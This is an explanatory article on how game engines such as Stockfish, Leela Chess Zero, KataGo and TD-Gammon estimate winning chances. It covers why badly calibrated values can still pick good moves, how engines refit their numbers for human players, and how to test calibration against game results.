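| Time in the match | Accuracy | ECE |
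|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 65.6% | 0.58% |
| 10 minutes | 73.6% | 0.68% |
| 15 minutes | 79.8% | 0.78% |

Accuracy rises by 14 points because more of the match has happened, while the ECE stays below 1%. A forecast can lack most of the relevant information and still be calibrated, as long as it stays close enough to 50%. Calibration varies by game. *ESTA* (2022), a data set for the shooter Counter-Strike, includes win-probability models with ECEs between 3.4% and 4.7% on one popular map.

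The clearest example of a missing input comes from Heroes of the Storm, another game between teams of five, in which the teams take turns choosing characters called heroes before a match. Segan, Pysher and Lipson (2026), in *Drafting for the Players*, started with a value function whose inputs were the heroes, the map and the players' skill tier, but not the players' identities. Experienced players did about 7 percentage points worse than it predicted on heroes they had never played, and 2 to 3 points better on heroes they played a lot. The errors for these two easily identified groups cancel in the average.

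Adding each player's history raised accuracy from 57.2% to 62.7% on 84,658 later games. The largest single gain came from knowing how often each player had used the hero. Ratings alone added at most 0.6 percentage points, because the game already matches teams of similar strength. On a chess site that pairs equal players, leaving out the ratings might likewise do little harm on average but much more in the occasional mismatch.

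The extra inputs reduced the problem but did not remove it. Segan and colleagues report a calibration slope, which is 1 if differences between forecasts match differences in results and below 1 if the forecasts are too spread out. The slope was 0.956 overall but only 0.84 to 0.87 for players with three or fewer earlier games on their hero.

The position can also leave out the kind of match. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) took models trained on Quick Match, the game's casual mode, tested them on ranked matches, and found calibration slopes of 0.40 to 0.55. At a slope of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, a side given a 70% chance of winning wins about 60% of the time.

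Time has a similar effect. In *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, Guan and Tung (2026) predict professional games from the teams' long-term strength, their recent results and which side picks first. The slope was 0.978 in a test that moved forward through the seasons, but 0.81 on a separate set of games held out from training. Prices on the betting market Polymarket predicted the games better than the model did. Traders can use news about players and teams that the model doesn't receive, but the comparison doesn't show whether this explains the difference.

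Adding an input doesn't always help. When Mishra gave the decision trees in the cricket study a rough indicator of whether the batter had settled in, the log loss changed by only 0.0004.

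## Why can an engine play well with a badly calibrated value?

An engine uses its values to choose between moves, so its play depends more on how those values rank the moves than on how accurate each value is. Suppose three moves have true winning chances of 60%, 55% and 40%. An engine that rates them at 90%, 80% and 20% still picks the best move, even though its estimate for that move is 30 percentage points too high.

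### When distorted values change the move

A greedy player tries each legal move, evaluates the resulting position and plays the move with the highest value V. Let g be any function that gives a larger output for a larger input. If V(a) > V(b), then g(V(a)) > g(V(b)), so the player picks the same move whether it uses V or g(V). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) gives the example of a perfect value function with a constant added to it, which looks inaccurate but would still let a greedy player play perfectly. The distortion has to be the same for every position the player compares. An engine that overrates only attacking positions will play too many attacking moves.

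Minimax search, the traditional method in chess programs, is also unaffected. It takes the maximum value at one player's turns and the minimum at the other's, on the assumption that each side picks its best move. Both operations use only the order of the values, so the chosen move stays the same as long as g treats the two players alike.

Monte Carlo tree search takes averages, which depend on the size of the differences. Suppose a search has visited two positions after each of two moves, and g makes the values too extreme:

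| | True chances | Average | Distorted values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 60% and 60% | 60% | 62% and 62% | 62% |
| Move B | 85% and 33% | 59% | 95% and 30% | 62.5% |

The distortion keeps all the positions in the same order but gives move B the higher average. More search would probably correct this, because it would visit the opponent's good reply to move B more often, which would lower move B's average.

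The search also weighs values against a bonus for moves it has explored little. In the form that Neumann and Gros give, each simulation follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, P(a) is its policy probability, N(a) is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. If a distortion halves every Q, the bonus counts twice as much relative to Q, which has the same effect as doubling c.

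If two moves have equal policy probabilities and their values stay 0.1 apart on the scale from −1 to +1, a search with c = 1 and 800 simulations gives the worse move about 116 simulations. At that point, value plus exploration bonus is equal for both moves. Halving all values raises the worse move's share to about 192 simulations, and doubling them lowers it to about 64. The engine plays the better move in each case, but it spends a different share of its time on the worse one. Developers can largely offset a uniform distortion by adjusting c.

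### Shared errors in TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, played at master level with clearly inaccurate values. Its network learned from self-play to estimate equity, the average number of points a player will win or lose. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that these estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often depends on smaller differences. In one position from a 1988 World Cup final, TD-Gammon preferred a different move from the one the world's highest-rated player chose. The program then played out both moves thousands of times with random dice, and its own choice came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, a margin no larger than its usual error.

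Tesauro attributes this to the similarity of the positions the program compares. They all result from small changes to the same position, and a network tends to make similar errors on similar positions. If it overrates every candidate by about a tenth of a point, the error cancels in the comparison, as in Wu's example of two similar Go moves.

If two estimates each have a typical error s, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the typical error of their difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s = 0.1 points, this is 0.14 if the errors are independent and 0.03 if their correlation is 0.95. Tesauro infers the high correlation from the program's strong play and from the way networks generalize. The strong play is well supported. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point, and Kit Woolsey, another leading player, analyzed dozens of its games and judged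 its positional play better than his own.

The cancellation doesn't help when the program has to compare a value with a fixed number. In backgammon, a player can offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or give up the current stake. Accepting is right if the expected loss at the doubled stakes is less than 1 point, which means an equity above −0.5. (This ignores later doubles.) Some defeats, called gammons, count double. Suppose the opponent wins 30% of the games, loses 50% normally and loses 20% by a gammon:

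- The true equity is 0.30 − 0.50 − 2 × 0.20 = −0.60, so the opponent should decline.
- A program that puts the risk of a gammon at 5% instead of 20% gets 0.30 − 0.65 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.45, and accepts.

According to the web page *the neural net backgammon programs* (2001), the bias in TD-Gammon's value estimates had little effect on its moves but hurt its doubling decisions, and Woolsey confirmed that it accepted too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimated its risk of losing a gammon. A Go engine likewise decides whether to resign by comparing its value with a fixed number, so that decision also depends on the level of the value.

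### Why the best-looking move is overrated

Choosing the move with the highest estimate creates an upward bias, even when each move's estimate is right on average. Suppose ten moves each give a true winning chance of 50%, and the engine's estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest estimate averages 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%.

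The bias grows with the number of moves:

| Equally good moves | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% |
| 50 | 61.2% |

All the moves here are equally good, so the engine's choice doesn't hurt its play. But a user who reads the top move's value as a chance of winning will be too optimistic.

Calibration over all positions doesn't remove this bias. Suppose true winning chances vary from position to position with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%. The variance of the estimates is then 20² + 5² = 425, of which 400 comes from real differences between positions. A calibrated network would move each estimate toward 50%, keeping 400/425, or 94%, of its original distance. The highest of the ten would still average about 57.2%. The network overrates the moves it ranks first and underrates others, and these errors cancel out over all positions.

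Correlated errors reduce the bias. If the ten errors have a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of their variance can affect the ranking, and the highest estimate averages 52.4%. The shared part of the error still shifts all ten values up or down together, typically by 4.7 points.

Averaging also helps. If the search averages 25 positions after each move and their errors are independent, the typical error falls from 5 points to 1, and the highest average is about 51.5%. Averaging doesn't remove an error shared by every continuation of one move but not by those of the other moves. For example, a move may create a group of stones that the network wrongly evaluates as safe. The move then stays overrated until the search goes deep enough to show that the group dies.

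In a game with alternating turns, the opponent's choices push the estimate back down. Suppose each of the ten moves has ten replies, all truly worth 50%, with independent errors of the same typical size. Minimax search scores each move by the reply that looks worst for the engine, which lowers the move's estimate to about 42.3% on average. The highest of those ten estimates averages about 46.5%, which is below the true 50%. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that something similar happens when a program trains its values on the values of the next positions, with an overestimate for one player becoming an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier. They suggest this may explain why their training was stable.

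### What search does to the value

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search may suit neural networks because it averages their errors, which tend to cancel over a large set of positions. Minimax search, they argue, carries the largest errors back to the root. They don't measure the errors.

Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured a related effect in Crazy Stone, a program for Go on a 9×9 board. It had no neural network and evaluated positions by playing random games to the end. Coulom took 1,500 positions from self-play and compared different ways of combining the results with a reference value from twice as many simulations. The table shows the average error in points of score:

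| Simulations | Highest value of any move | Average of all simulations | Coulom's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +37.0 | −3.3 | −1.4 |
| 1,024 | +7.9 | −4.9 | +0.1 |
| 16,384 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 262,144 | +0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The highest value was far too high at first because, as Coulom explains, the move with the best score was usually just the luckiest. The average was too low because it included simulations spent on bad moves. The reference value came from Coulom's own mixture of the two methods rather than the true value of the position, so the comparison favors the mixture. The effect is also probably smaller in a modern engine. Each random game adds new noise, but a neural network returns the same number whenever it evaluates the same position, so its errors can average out only over different positions.

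The raw value and the search value have different sources of error. Training pushes the raw value towards game results, but nothing directly fits the search value to how often players win. The search value depends on how the search divides its visits between good and bad moves, and on which errors in the raw values move selection favors. It could therefore be uncalibrated even if the network's raw values are calibrated.

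A small experiment from August 2018 shows how much the numbers can change as a search gets longer. In the thread that Spight had started on the accuracy of winrates, Jan van Rongen analyzed one game between top professionals with a single Leela Zero network. He measured how far the professionals' moves fell below the engine's own choices, in percentage points of winrate:

| Simulations per move | Black's average shortfall | White's average shortfall |
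|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 6,400 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 25,600 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 51,200 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 409,600 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With 1,600 simulations, the professionals seemed to lose about 3 points per move. Most of that loss disappeared by about 50,000 simulations. Selection bias would produce this pattern, because the engine's first choice is the move most likely to be overrated. But a short search may also have missed the strengths of the professionals' moves, and we can't separate the two explanations using the averages. In a game between strong amateurs, the apparent loss was still 1.5 points for Black and 1.9 for White at 409,600 simulations, perhaps because the amateurs made more real mistakes.

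The experiment doesn't measure calibration, since van Rongen didn't compare the values with game results. It doesn't compare raw values with search values either, because even the shortest search had 1,600 simulations. After 50,000 simulations, more search with the same network no longer changed the average, but any error that the network makes throughout the tree would remain.

More search can even make the chosen move worse. In Husna's endgame puzzles, White moves first and can always force a win. On one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing one as the search went on. It gave high winrates to both winning and losing moves, which was roughly right for a won position but put the moves in the wrong order. In another puzzle with a single winning move, every move's winrate stayed below 40% even after more than 200,000 simulations, and KataGo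 spent almost all the later visits on a losing move.

### Correct moves beside false values

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check a network on every legal position. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games, with 25 simulations per move. It soon played perfectly, which in tic-tac-toe means drawing against a perfect opponent. They compared its raw values with the exact game-theoretic values. Values range from −1 to +1, so the squared error can reach 4 if the network is certain of a loss in a won position.

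The squared error was above 3 in about 4% of the positions. In a won position, that is a value below −0.73, or a winning chance of less than 14%. In one example, the policy head favored the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. Grupen and colleagues also found many false values in Connect Four and a larger version of tic-tac-toe, but in those games they searched for them by forcing AlphaZero to play the moves it rated worst.

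The network may still have been well calibrated on its own games despite these false values. A calibration test on self-play weights each position by how often it occurs, so positions that almost never occur hardly affect the ECE. A network could pass such a test and still be confidently wrong in 4% of all legal positions. A prediction can also differ from the game-theoretic value and still be a correct forecast for imperfect players. But when a player can win on the next move and the engine reliably finds that move, a confident prediction that the player will lose is wrong both as a game-theoretic value and as a forecast.

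Grupen and colleagues also measured how much the policy and the values disagreed. They turned the values into move probabilities, making each probability proportional to e raised to the value of the move, and compared these with the probabilities from the search. This measure can show disagreement even when both the values and the search are correct. With one winning move and four losing ones, exact values of +1 and −1 give the winning move a probability of only 65%, while a search can correctly give it 100%. That may partly explain why a version trained from random starting positions had very few false values but still scored badly on agreement. The direct comparison with exact values doesn't have this problem.

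Neumann and Gros argue that AlphaZero's value head mainly determines its moves, which seems at first to conflict with perfect play from such values. In the search formula, the policy head affects only the exploration bonus, which shrinks as a move gets more visits, while the other term, Q, is an average of values. In their thought experiment, random values would make the engine play almost at random, but equal policy probabilities for all moves would only weaken it somewhat.

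The two accounts are compatible because a value head can be wrong about one position without giving random values everywhere. The engine chooses a move by comparing the positions that follow it, so the raw value of the current position doesn't affect the choice. If a move wins immediately, the search uses the actual result instead of the value head's output. A tic-tac-toe game lasts at most nine moves, so even 25 simulations often reach its end. The policy head also has more influence in a short search. With c = 2, the setting Grupen and colleagues used, a move with a policy probability of 20% has a bonus of 0.33 after 5 of 25 visits, but only 0.11 after 100 of 800.

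Wrong values do little harm in positions that the engine never reaches and its search seldom visits. But the thought experiment would destroy the ranking of values in the positions that matter for choosing a move. In a longer game, the search reaches the end of the game less often and depends more on the value head.

Boige and colleagues tested how much accurate values help in Connect Four and in Hex on a 7×7 board. They compared AlphaZero with a simpler program that trained its network on the value of the best next position instead of the game's final result. In both games, the simpler program's raw values were closer to the exact values. Part of AlphaZero's larger error may not be a flaw, because its values describe imperfect self-play.

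AlphaZero made up for much of the difference by searching. With 512 simulations per move, it narrowly beat the simpler program at Connect Four, which looked only one move ahead and evaluated at most seven positions. At Hex, the simpler program won clearly. Boige and colleagues then put the simpler program's values into AlphaZero's search, keeping AlphaZero's policy head. The combination made fewer mistakes against a perfect opponent at every search length they tried. A similar swap also strengthened another AlphaZero-type program at Othello and 9×9 Go. Search can compensate for inaccurate values, but the same search plays better with more accurate ones. The swap changed both how the values ranked positions and how high the values were, so the improvement can't be credited to better calibration alone.

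## How do engines refit their numbers to a given group of players?

An engine can play well with distorted values, but a person who reads them as chances of winning needs them to be on the right scale. Recalibration corrects the scale after training. An analyst collects games from a group of players, records the engine's number for each position and the result of the game, and fits a curve to these pairs. The program then displays the curve's value instead of the engine's number.

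The displayed value describes the games used in the fit. It also depends on the features the analyst uses to group positions, such as the engine's score and the stage of the game, as a member of the chess-programming forum TalkChess pointed out in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*.

### Logistic and isotonic curves

A logistic curve has the form

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kx))

where x is the engine's number, with zero for an even position, and k sets the steepness. Doubling k halves the lead needed for any given expected score. The analyst looks for the k with the lowest squared error or cross-entropy. Temperature scaling, the standard correction in the League of Legends study, is the same fit applied to a network's logits. A curve with one parameter needs few games, but it imposes the same S-shape on every population.

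Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher engine number never means a worse average result. The program sorts the positions by the engine's number. Wherever a group has a lower average result than the group before it, the program merges the two and gives both their joint average. It repeats this until the averages no longer fall anywhere. For four groups of equal size:

| Engine's number | Actual results | Isotonic fit |
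|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% | 57% | 55% |
| 70% | 53% | 55% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% |

The fitted curve rises in flat steps. It can follow any rising shape, but it needs more data, especially at the ends. If players happened to win all five positions with the highest original estimates, the fitted value for those positions would be 100%. The steps also create ties. If positions originally rated 60% and 70% fell on the same step, an engine that chose its moves by the fitted values couldn't rank one above the other.

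Keren fitted the curves for Stockfish at 1500 Elo by isotonic regression to help decide when a hidden helper should give a weak player one strong move. In the simplest version, the helper steps in if the strong move raises the expected score by more than a fixed threshold, so the size of the numbers matters as well as their order. The refitted values worked substantially better than Stockfish's own. Keren also tried a neural network that could only produce rising curves, but the isotonic fit led to better decisions about when to step in. The isotonic fit also had a lower squared error, though that alone proves little, because isotonic regression by definition has the lowest squared error of any rising curve on the data used to fit it.

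### From Stockfish's score to a probability

Stockfish evaluates positions with a neural network too, but its output is a score in internal units and was never meant as a chance of winning. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 19, the developers rescored all of the training positions with a strong Leela network, so the training draws on another engine's evaluations. The program's search then produces a score v for the player to move, and two curves turn this into probabilities:

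win = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v)/b))

loss = 1 / (1 + exp((a + v)/b))

The number a is the score at which the player wins half the games, and b determines how gradually the chance of winning changes around that score. A loss is a win for the opponent, so its formula is the same with −v in place of v. The remaining probability is the chance of a draw.

Stockfish uses the same a to calculate the centipawns that users see. It displays 100 · v/a, so +100 means a 50% chance of winning. Stockfish introduced this convention with version 15.1 in December 2022. Before that, +100 was tied to the value of a pawn, and scores were somewhat larger.

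The developers' instructions, Stockfish's *WDL model*, describe the fit in three steps:

1. The developers download games from Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers on which they test changes to the engine.
2. A program counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and score occurs. In one sample entry, the combination of a draw, move 1, full material and a score of 35 centipawns occurs 668,132 times.
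3. A script converts the centipawns back to internal units and fits a and b.

The two parameters have to vary during the game. When the developers added the first version of the model in 2020, they explained that a player with a score of +1 is more likely to win in the early middlegame than in a late endgame. Next Chess Move, a site that tests new versions of Stockfish, reprints their notes in *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020). The first version used the move number to track the stage of the game. The current one uses material, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Both sides together start with 78 points. The reference point for a is 58, which is what remains after the players exchange queens and one pawn each.

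The script chooses the coefficients that give the observed results the highest probability, which is equivalent to minimizing the cross-entropy. The developers adopted this method in January 2024, in an update that also fixed an error that had shifted the model by eight moves (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*, 2024). The error didn't show in Stockfish's moves because the model affects only the display.

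### The update of 1 September 2026

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives the full output of a recent fit, which used 109,147,283 positions from 2,046,412 games, or about 53 per game. At 58 points of material, a is 304 and b is 61. With a score of zero, each side has about a 0.7% chance of winning, and the chance of a draw is 98.7%.

For other amounts of material, the fit gives a as a polynomial. With m for the material divided by 58,

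a = −142.7m³ + 372.4m² − 340.7m + 415.2

and b has a similar formula. The table uses both to show what an internal score of 304 is worth at different stages:

| Material on the board | a | b | Chance of winning at v = 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (all pieces) | 283 | 71 | 57% |
| 58 | 304 | 61 | 50% |
| 30 | 319 | 59 | 44% |
| 17 | 344 | 62 | 35% |

The previous value of a was 385, so an internal score of 304 used to appear as about 79 centipawns (78 in the developers' notes). It now appears as 100. Before the update, users who saw +78 would have thought Stockfish's chance of winning was well below 50%. If b was still close to 71, its value in the March 2025 fit, the old curve gave Stockfish about a 24% chance of winning from those positions. In the new games, it won about half of them.

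A new network probably caused the fall in *a*. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that the developers added one on 19 August, and the games used for the refit start with a version dated less than half an hour later. If the new network gives smaller scores for the same winning chances, *a* has to fall. The September notes don't give a cause, but the developers had refitted the model after a network change before, in February 2023, so that +1 would again mean a 50% chance of winning (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230202-1658*, 2023). Other refits have changed the constant by different amounts. It rose from 329 to 368 in Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, but only from 372 to 377 in *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025) and from 377 to 385 in *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026), both also from Next Chess Move.

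The probabilities hold only for games between Stockfish and a nearly equal version of itself, played with 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, from openings that favor one side. The openings are unbalanced because top engines draw almost every game from a balanced start, and a fit needs wins and losses. Even so, half of the positions in the September data came from drawn games. According to the notes that Next Chess Move reprints for the rise to 368, the developers used only games played on a single processor thread. They also left out positions with fewer than 17 points of material because including them made the fit worse for fuller boards; a polynomial with four coefficients can't fit every stage of the game equally well.

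Stockfish's documentation warns that the chances depend on the opponent and the time control. It also predicts that a score of zero will come closer to a certain draw as engines improve. The two published fits don't show this yet. The chance of a draw at a score of zero fell from 99.0% in March 2025 to 98.7% in September 2026, but a change that small could easily come from the new network or the shape of the curve.

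### Curves for human players

Lichess converts Stockfish's centipawns with a curve fitted to human games. Its formula simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · centipawns))

Despite the name, this is an expected score. An even position gets 50%, although some of those games end in draws.

In *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), the developer who fitted the constant describes the work, which replaced a formula set by hand. The developer started with all the Lichess games from June 2022, more than 87 million, and kept only those in which both players were rated at least 2300 and had eight minutes or more. The final sample also excluded very short games, abandoned games and losses on time, which left 75,000 data points. Few Lichess users are that strong, so the curve probably overstates how safe a lead is for most of them. Leaving out losses on time also makes leads look safer, because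 some of those players were winning when their time ran out.

jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, found the curve too flat for grandmasters. The blogger analyzed about 4,500 classical games and kept those with a player rated above 2500 and a rating difference below 50. The best logistic fit had k = 0.007545, about twice Lichess's constant. The table compares the three curves, with Stockfish's at 58 points of material:

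| Centipawns | Stockfish: win | Stockfish: expected score | Lichess formula | Grandmaster fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +50 | 7.5% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| +100 | 50% | 75% | 59% | 68% |
| +200 | 99% | 99.7% | 68% | 82% |
| +300 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 91% |

At +100, Stockfish's model gives an expected score of 75% and Lichess's formula gives 59%. Lichess's formula reaches 75% at about +298. For small leads, Lichess's formula gives the higher score, because Stockfish almost always holds a draw when it is half a pawn behind and people often don't.

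The comparison is only approximate, because the centipawns may differ. The Lichess developer used evaluations from before Stockfish 15.1, when +100 didn't yet mean a 50% chance of winning. When a user asked how both curves could be right in the Lichess forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, another member answered that the centipawns are the same and only the players differ. That is correct only if both curves were fitted to the same version of Stockfish.

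plentifulnoodles, in *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, measured how the curve changes with rating, using Lichess games from July 2021. Each sample had 1,000 three-minute games between players within 150 points of some average rating, and the study fitted a logistic curve to each sample. The higher the rating, the steeper the curve. In equal positions and at −1, weak and strong players scored about the same, and the gap opened from about −3. The fits for different time limits showed by far the flattest curve in one-minute games and little change beyond three minutes. The post ends by concluding that the chances don't depend on the time control, which its own one-minute games contradict.

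A logistic curve also seems to approach certainty too fast. In the same study's slowest games, with 45 minutes per player plus 45 seconds per move, players at about −3 still scored 25%, just as Lichess's formula predicts. But players at about −5 scored 20%, where the formula gives 14%. jk_182 likewise found that the logistic fit overestimated grandmasters' scores at +3 and above, and got closer with a curve based on the arctangent, which flattens out more slowly. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) solve the problem by adding a floor and a ceiling:

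e = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + exp(−Bv))

For more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000, A was about 0.025. The expected score therefore stays below 97.5% however large the advantage, and the losing side's remaining 2.5% is equivalent to drawing one hopeless position in 20 or winning one in 40. The fit looks almost perfect, but according to the notes it treats positions from the same game as independent. The notes also describe the dependence on rating as a nasty problem, because anyone who converts scores to expectations has to decide which players' expectation to use.

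### Leela's adjustment for rating

Leela Chess Zero's win/draw/loss (WDL) output already consists of probabilities, but they describe its self-play games. Since version 0.30, users can enter the players' ratings to get adjusted probabilities. Leela calculates these with a model of how ratings affect results, rather than fitting a new curve for each group of players. Lower ratings for both players make draws less likely and wins and losses more likely. A rating difference shifts the probabilities towards the stronger player, an adjustment that chess programmers call contempt.

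Stockfish's two formulas illustrate both changes. With the score measured in pawns, a = 1, and a score of 0.33 with b = 0.61 gives White the probabilities in the first row below. The sizes of the two adjustments are made up.

| | White wins | Draw | Black wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela against itself | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Two weaker players (b rises to 0.91) | 32% | 49% | 19% |
| The same, with White the stronger (score rises to 0.63) | 40% | 46% | 14% |

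The blog post *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* shows the same pattern in a real game. Setting the rating to 2800 lowered the estimated chance of a draw throughout the game, and then entering a 100-point rating advantage for Black raised Black's estimated chances.

The adjustment assumes, among other things, that a rating sums up how accurately someone plays, whatever the position. The ratings are for fast games, and Leela Chess Zero's developers suggest adding 50 points each time the thinking time doubles. Users also have to enter the network's predicted draw rate from the starting position, which ranges from about 43% to 65% across networks.

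The weakest assumption concerned the rating scale. Engine developers measure strength in games from nearly decisive openings, and below about 2800 those ratings differ sharply from ordinary ones. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that to simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player, users of version 0.30 should have entered 2750 and 2550. Entering the real ratings produced too large a difference in strength and too many mistakes, and ratings below 2200 gave unreasonable results. Version 0.31 corrected the conversion and accepts ratings down to 1500. Neither of the developers' two posts compares the adjusted probabilities with the results of human games, so the claim that they are "more realistic" is plausible but has no published test behind it.

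Unlike Stockfish's model, this adjustment can change the engine's moves, because the search uses the adjusted numbers. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, the grandmaster Sadler describes asking Leela for openings that maximize the winning chances against an opponent rated 400 points lower. Leela doesn't play like the weaker player, though. Its search still finds tactics far above the level entered, and the policy head doesn't use the ratings. The developers therefore recommend searching at least 10,000 positions, so that the adjusted values can outweigh the policy head's move probabilities.

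### A curve over komi in Go

A Go program can build the curve into the network. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, replaced the single winning chance of the Leela Zero program with two outputs, α and β. The chance that the player to move wins with x extra points is

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

where k is the komi from that player's side, positive for White and negative for Black. The sum α + k is the expected lead in points, and β measures how firmly that lead decides the game. With a lead of 5 points and β = 0.5, the player wins 92% of the time. Take away 3 points and the chance drops to 73%. One position therefore has a whole curve of winning chances, one for each handicap.

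A game result can't determine both the lead and β. A 70% chance of winning fits a lead of 0.85 points with β = 1 just as well as a lead of 8.5 points with β = 0.1. To separate them, Morandin and colleagues had the program play from the same position with different komi. Each position in a training game had a 2% chance of starting a new game from that point, with the komi reset so that the position was even by the network's estimate. Complete games also used a range of komi values. On a 7×7 board, the estimated lead near the end of a game was typically within half a point of the true one. The researchers couldn't get this result without the extra games.

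The curve describes games SAI plays against itself, so it adjusts for handicap but not for the strength of the players. Some versions of SAI also use the curve to evaluate positions as if the player ahead had given up some points. At 99%, a good move and a wasteful one get nearly the same estimate, and this adjustment moves the estimates towards 50%, where differences in score affect them more. The most extreme version treats every position as even and plays for as many points as possible. Its estimates are useless as forecasts, but they help SAI win by more points.

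### Errors that a curve can't repair

A recalibration curve gives the same output to every position with the same input, so it can't remove the grouping loss among them. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) measured this loss in 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within 10 centipawns of zero. The data came from Lichess games in October 2025, in which players reached these positions about 16 million times.

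Park noted that neither Stockfish's curve nor Lichess's takes the players' ratings into account, and instead predicted White's score from both ratings and the time control. The difference between the actual and predicted scores, which Park calls the skew, shows whether a position favors one side in human play. Chance would produce some differences, so Park split the accounts into two groups at random, kept only games between players in the same group, and measured each skew once per group. Among positions from the same opening, a skew of 10 points in one group went with about 7 points in the other. Measurement noise can explain the 3-point difference. In games from June 2026, eight months later, the figure was about 9.

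Most of the skews are small, with a median of about 1.8 percentage points. But 71 positions favored the same side by at least 5 points in both groups. Shuffling the results within each opening produced about 24 such positions on average. The 71 included sharp lines, such as one from the Englund Gambit, and quiet positions with no apparent tactics. The side that did worse also took longer to move, 4.2 seconds against 2.5 in the strongly skewed positions.

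Park can't tell whether the positions are harder for one side. Players choose their openings, and those who enter a rare line may have studied it, which would also explain why they move faster. Whatever the cause, a curve based only on the engine's score will be wrong for each of the 71. Adding an input such as the opening could reduce the error, just as adding material improves Stockfish's fit. But each split leaves fewer games for fitting each curve.

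A fit can also become outdated whenever the engine's developers install a new network, because the relation between centipawns and results can change. Lichess says that it analyzes games with the latest Stockfish. If it keeps its constant, a position that rose from +234 to +300 in the September update also rises from 70% to 75% in Lichess's formula, even with the same people playing the same moves. Human play may change more slowly. Park's predictions from October 2025 still held in June 2026, when White's average score between equally rated blitz players was 51.5%, as before, but this tests only how ratings relate to results.

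## How can calibration be tested against actual results?

An engine's win probabilities are best tested against the results of games that nobody used to train the network or fit a recalibration curve. In June 2020, Yakago outlined such a test for amateur Go, in which an engine would evaluate a sample of positions from a database of online games and someone would count how often the side it rated between 70% and 75% went on to win. Bill Spight replied that, as far as he knew, such statistics didn't exist even for an engine's own self-play. In Spight's thread of August 2018, moha had already suggested getting them from the millions of self-play games that Leela Zero had published, by plotting the actual share of wins for each stated winrate, separately for different parts of the game.

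### A test anyone can run

1. **Fix the engine.** Write down the network, the program version, the rules and the number of simulations per position. A limit in simulations is easier to repeat than a limit in seconds. Searching on several processor threads adds randomness, so Haque and colleagues used one thread in their endgame study.
2. **Name the player population.** It could be the engine's own games at its training settings, or blitz games between players rated 1500 to 1700. For professional Go, *PGD* (2022) is a data set of 98,043 games analyzed with KataGo. KataGo can take account of each game's rules and komi, which early versions of Leela Zero couldn't, and the wrong komi would distort the values.
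3. **Use new games.** Dziwniel and Lu tested on games from May 2026, later than anything in the training data of the networks they compared. For self-play, stop training and let the final network play new games. Never split one game between fitting and testing, because its positions share a result.
4. **Record two values for each position.** The raw value comes from a single evaluation by the network, and the search value from the full search. Also note the move number, the players' ratings, any time left on the clock and how the game ended.
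5. **Compare like with like.** A single-number chess value is an expected score, as LCZero explains, so its counterpart is the average number of points. A position rated 50% that players always draw would look badly wrong next to a win rate of 0%. A WDL output needs a separate diagram for each result.
6. **Draw the reliability diagrams,** one for raw values and one for search values.
7. **Repeat for smaller groups,** such as openings and endgames, rating bands, or positions with a capturing race. Choose the groups before looking at the results. With 20 groups and 95% intervals, even a perfectly calibrated engine would fail in about one of them by chance.

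Long games contribute more positions than short ones. A tester who wants every game to count equally can draw the same number of positions from each game, or weight each position by one divided by the number of positions taken from its game.

### Games that an engine ended

Many engine games stop before the rules of the game produce a result. In Wu's test matches between KataGo and other programs, engines resigned when their winrate fell below 2%. In the tournaments in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Stockfish acted as referee and ended a game once its evaluation passed 1,300 centipawns for either side. These cutoffs save time and probably do little harm when measuring playing strength, but in a calibration test they can hide the errors the test is meant to find.

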